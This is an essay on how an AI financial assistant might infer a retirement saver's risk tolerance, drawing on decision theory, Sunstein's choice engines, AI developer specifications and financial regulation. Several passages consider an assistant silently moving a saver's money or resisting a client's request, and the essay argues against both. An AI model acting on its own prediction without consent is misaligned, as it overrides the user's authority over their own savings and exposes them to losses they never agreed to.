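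A question with a preselected answer is less reliable, but its errors all favor that answer. Suppose that 40% of savers accept whatever the assistant has preselected and the rest answer truthfully. If a saver is equally likely to prefer 74% or 20% and accepts a preselected 74%, the chance that they prefer 74% rises only to 71%, which is still too low to act on. If the assistant preselects 20% and the saver asks for more, the request reflects what they want. Preselecting the current fund is therefore safer, because a saver who wants to move has to say so. But a saver who accepts a preselected 20% has revealed little, because there is still a 29% chance that they would prefer 74%.

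### Representing the saver or selling a tool

Some people would object that the formula treats risk as a means to an end. Clatterbuck and colleagues ask whether attitudes to risk matter in themselves or only as a strategy for getting other things. In their example, a financial adviser secretly makes an extremely risky bet with a cautious client's retirement savings, and it pays off. If the client cares only about money, they have lost nothing of value, but if they also care about not having their savings put at risk, the adviser has deprived them of something even though the bet paid off.

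The two answers lead to different kinds of AI agent. A proxy agent represents its user, as an executor represents an estate, and should adopt the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool has an attitude that its developer has set or limited, and people choose among such tools much as they choose among the funds in a 401(k). Clatterbuck and colleagues think a developer could also choose something in between, such as a default attitude that adjusts partway toward the user's, or one that closely matches the user's unless the user's is unreasonable.

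Under the proxy model, the assistant should follow the saver's attitude to risk. The fund might reflect only the employer's attitude, so the model doesn't necessarily support leaving the saver at 20%. Without good evidence of the saver's attitude, the assistant has nothing to follow. Even with good evidence, it may have to choose between attitudes. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a client can dislike both short-term losses and the chance of having too little at retirement. Deferring to the first attitude favors bonds, while deferring to the second may favor shares.

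When a person's attitude to risk is unknown, the philosopher Lara Buchak argues, anyone deciding on their behalf should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. The loss formula supports a weaker version of this rule. If a γ of 2.5 and a γ of 9.3 are equally likely and the assistant can't ask, the best allocation to shares is about 31%, well below the midpoint between 20% and 74%. Buchak's rule would keep the saver at 20% if a γ of 9.3 counts as reasonable. Applying it to every inattentive saver would leave many people with far less in shares than they want.

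The tool model has the opposite problem. As an example of experts limiting the choice to reasonable options, Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a menu of model portfolios from the broker Charles Schwab, with 30%, 60% and 80% in stocks. An assistant confined to that menu could not recommend the saver's 20% stock allocation, even to someone who had studied every fund and preferred that allocation.

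The choice of model also affects who is responsible for a bad result. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two car crashes from 2016. The driver of a Tesla was supposed to supervise the car, so it could make sense to hold the driver accountable. The passenger in a Google car was not supposed to supervise it, and Google accepted some responsibility. By the same reasoning, if the assistant silently moves the saver to 74% shares and prices collapse, the developer bears more responsibility than if the saver had approved the move after seeing the likely losses.

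Silent correction quickly becomes harder to justify if savers care about being consulted. Correcting is worth at most $590 a year to this saver. If having their savings moved without permission bothers them more than losing that amount would, silent correction can't be worthwhile, even when the assistant is sure about their γ.

### Choice engines and the burden of proof

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more optimistic about AI that steers people. In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), he writes that an AI-powered "choice engine" could save people money or time and help them avoid what economists call internalities, the costs that people impose on their future selves through poor information or behavioral biases. Because people care about different things, Sunstein wants these systems to be highly personalized and to leave users largely free to choose. He also warns that self-interested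 companies could use them to exploit people's biases.

In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2025) argues that choice engines can correct biases while preserving autonomy. They could also account for costs to other people, and might sometimes require users to do so. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) connects the argument to John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who based their defense of freedom of choice partly on who has the relevant knowledge.

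That connection can also count against the proposal. If people should choose for themselves because they know their own situation best, the case for letting them choose weakens as AI comes to know it better. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a critique of Sunstein's latest paper, argues that the greatest danger is that the choice engine might work. Users can always reject a recommendation, but once they learn that the recommendations are nearly always right, they may stop considering the alternatives.

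The assistant knows more than the saver about fees, past returns and how much a fund could lose, but it probably knows less about how the saver would feel after losing $10,000, or whether a sibling might need a loan next year. A choice engine could explain the funds and point out that the 20% was a default. That would correct the likely information failure without deciding how much risk the saver should want.

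Bernheim and co-authors set a higher standard for overruling people because they would rather miss a poor choice than discard a sound one. For the saver with a 20% default, the loss formula happens to be strict too, with a required *p* of 79%. With a 74% default, the formula would allow a move to 20% at a *p* of only 21%, but Bernheim's standard would not relax in the same way. A saver who had deliberately chosen 74% should be able to keep it even if the assistant thought there was a one-in-four chance they would regret it.

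The standard matters less when the saver never made a choice, because there is no judgment to overrule. If the assistant can't yet tell whether the saver chose the fund, this argument justifies asking the saver but not moving the money.

### The developers' rules and the regulators'

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to models' growing need to understand people's intentions and values, so that they can use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that applies directly to the saver. In it, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants would substitute its own judgment for theirs. The model may bring up overlooked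 consequences and help a person reflect, but it should not treat a prediction of what they would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

This rules out a silent correction even where the formula allows one. An assistant that is 95% sure the saver would choose 74% after studying the funds still has only a prediction. The position follows from OpenAI's general approach. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal rather than one for its models to pursue autonomously. OpenAI wants its models to follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, within a set order of authority, partly because it values human autonomy.

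Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how models should use conversations, memories and other context to infer what people intend and prefer. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI wants models to use this context without overgeneralizing from it, and to work it in silently or naturally where possible. This approach is sensible for a user's favorite cuisine but risky for an inferred γ, because a saver who isn't told that the assistant has classed them as cautious has no reason to object.

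In Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions within their own life and to care about the user's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. They caution against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants and tell Claude to ask when there is genuine ambiguity. They also consider it a failure if Claude asks more clarifying questions than a simple task needs, or gives poor answers to financial questions out of excessive caution.

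One of their coding examples suggests how this could work for the saver. If a user asks Claude to fix one bug and Claude notices others, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. Similarly, if the saver asks about the account's fees, the assistant could answer and then mention that the fund looks like an employer's default with little in shares. This would inform the saver without quizzing them about risk or moving their money.

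Both documents describe how the models are intended to behave. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge something similar about Claude. Neither company has published a probability at which an assistant should stop asking and act.

Financial regulators set more specific requirements for human advisers. Under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest, in force since 2020, a broker needs a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in a retail customer's best interest. The broker has to consider the customer's investment profile, which includes age, other investments, time horizon, need for cash and risk tolerance. Under the European Union's suitability rules, a firm that can't obtain the information it needs about a client must not make a recommendation, and using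 an automated system does not reduce its responsibility.

If a broker has agreed to monitor a customer's account, the US regulator also treats silence after a review as an implicit recommendation to hold. General-purpose assistants may fall outside these rules, but the reasoning applies to any assistant that reviews an account every month. If it doesn't mention the 20%, the saver could reasonably conclude that the fund is fine.

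A profile can be complete even if no one has asked the right question. An assistant could read the 20%, enter "low" under risk tolerance, and recommend a cautious fund that matches the profile.

### Ways of asking

In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), Gabriel Carroll, James Choi and colleagues studied a company that required new employees to say whether they wanted to join its 401(k) plan. This requirement raised initial enrollment by 28 percentage points compared with letting employees sign up in their own time. After three months at the company, employees who had to choose showed a savings pattern that took 30 months to develop under voluntary sign-up.

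In the same researchers' model, a required choice works better when people procrastinate and want very different things, but a default works better when people know little about finance. The saver may well fit both descriptions. An assistant could help with the lack of knowledge by explaining the funds before asking. It has less power than an employer to prevent procrastination, because the saver can close the app. If they do, the assistant should record that they gave no answer, not that they declined to change.

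A user's answer can depend on which figures the assistant shows first. In the Schwab figures that Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce, a portfolio with 30% in stocks returned 8.1% a year and had a largest loss of 14.0%, while one with 80% in stocks returned 10.0% and had a largest loss of 44.4%. These are hypothetical results based on past markets. For a saver with $50,000, the 80% portfolio would earn about $950 more in an average year, with a possible loss of $22,200 instead of $7,000. Over 30 years at those rates, it would grow to about $872,000 instead of $517,000.

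Caution looks wise when a saver compares one-year returns, but expensive when they compare 30-year returns. Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler found in 1999 that university staff who saw 30-year returns put about twice as much of their retirement money in shares as those who saw one-year returns. For a 30-year-old saver, the 30-year returns are probably more relevant, but that person still has to live through the bad years without selling. An assistant could show both and see whether the answer changes. Choosing 60% in shares both times would be good evidence of the saver's risk tolerance, while choosing 30% after one comparison and 80% after the other would show that they don't yet have a settled view.

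The timing of a question has a similar effect. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2022) models an automated adviser that has to decide how often to consult its client. The client's attitude to risk changes over time, so rare contact leaves the adviser with outdated information. But the client's reports also contain behavioral biases, such as a reaction to recent returns, and frequent contact lets these biases affect the portfolio more. The best schedule balances outdated information against bias. The researchers also argue that an adviser can improve its results by resisting when clients want to move out of shares in a downturn, because the reward for holding shares is often higher then.

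This favors reviewing the saver's risk tolerance on a fixed date, perhaps once a year, rather than asking the morning after a crash. A new job, a house purchase or a serious illness would justify an earlier review, since these can change how much the saver can afford to lose. Resisting the client is harder to justify for an assistant than for the adviser in the model. That adviser knows how the client's reports differ from their real attitude, but an assistant may not know whether a frightened saver is overreacting or has just discovered how much they dislike losses.

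A saver might also have no preference to report. CoPref, a user model introduced in June 2026, drops the usual assumption that people know what they want and only need to answer a clarifying question. It uses a distinction from economics between features buyers can check before a purchase, features they can judge only by using the product, and features they may be unable to judge even afterwards. A fund's fee belongs to the first group. How it feels to lose a third of the balance belongs to the second, and whether 70% was a better choice than 60% for this saver may belong to the third. People asked for a preference about a feature they can't yet judge will give an answer, but it may not be useful.

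In CoShop, a benchmark based on this model, an AI agent talks with a simulated shopper and recommends products. It succeeds only if it helps the shopper learn enough to say what they need. None of the five frontier models tested got above 56% accuracy, even with five turns of conversation. The agents could find suitable products, but the conversations did little to help shoppers learn what they wanted. Choosing a retirement fund is different from shopping, and simulated users only approximate real ones, but the result is a reason to doubt that a $160 question settles the matter. The earlier calculation assumed that the answer is right 80% of the time, which may be optimistic for a saver who is thinking about shares for the first time.

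Such a saver needs an explanation, and perhaps some experience, before being asked about percentages. They could follow an imaginary portfolio with 60% in shares for a year, or move a small part of their account into shares and see how they react. Neither fully substitutes for having $30,000 in shares during a crash, but either could give them a basis for an answer.

### Permission, records and changes the saver can undo

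A saver can usually reverse a change of funds inside a 401(k) without paying tax on the move, but can't recover what the money lost in the meantime. If shares fall 30% while 74% of the account is in them, moving back to the old fund, with 20% in shares, locks in a loss of $11,100, compared with $3,000 if the money had stayed there. A saver who pays no attention may not reverse the move at all, so an assistant shouldn't rely on them to notice and undo its mistakes.

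Smaller steps offer better protection. The assistant could propose directing only new contributions to a fund with more in shares, or moving from 20% to 40% and reviewing the result after a year. The first step helps most because the loss rises with the square of the gap between the saver's allocation and the best one for them. For a saver with a γ of 2.5, going from 20% to 40% cuts the yearly cost from about $590 to $235. If their γ is really 9.3, the step costs them $300 a year instead of the $2,190 that a full move would cost. The saver should approve each step, or at least the plan and its end date.

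Blanket permission is more doubtful. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied how people hand personal judgments and decisions to language models. In 68,000 prompts from public datasets, this became more common between 2023 and 2026, especially among younger users. They also analyzed 140,000 prompts that 52 participants had donated from their own histories. Participants were often unaware of how much they relied on AI in this way, and expressed dissatisfaction when they saw the analysis. The group is small, but the findings suggest that someone can delegate a decision without having chosen to.

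A saver who says "just handle my retirement account" might trust the assistant to choose an equity share, or might only want it to deal with the forms. Before acting, the assistant should find out which the saver means, and state the largest change and the largest likely loss that the permission covers. An instruction to raise the equity share in stages unless the saver objects is also weak permission if the notices go to an inbox the saver never reads.

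The saver needs to be able to see the estimate of their risk tolerance as well as the trades based on it. *ChatGPT knows everything about its users* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Futurism's report of a study of ChatGPT's stored memories. The study found that the chatbot had created 96% of them without being asked, and that 52% contained psychological insights about the user. Unrequested memories can be accurate, but these figures make it likely that people have profiles they did not write and may never have read.

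A better profile entry than "prefers low risk" would record that the saver has held a fund with 20% in shares for 60 months, that the fund appears to be the employer's default, and that the saver has not said whether it suits them. The assistant could keep its estimate of γ beside these facts, with a range and a date. A later model or a different assistant could then estimate the saver's risk tolerance from the evidence instead of relying on an earlier guess.

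Letting the saver edit the entry helps only if they look at it. Someone who hasn't opened a fund brochure in five years is unlikely to check a settings page, so leaving the estimate unedited doesn't show that they agree with it, just as leaving their fund unchanged doesn't show that they agree with that. The assistant should show the estimate when it is about to use it. Before recommending a fund at the saver's next job, for example, it could explain that it has been assuming they are cautious, based mainly on a default, and that it would recommend about 74% in shares instead of 20% if they had a more typical attitude to risk.
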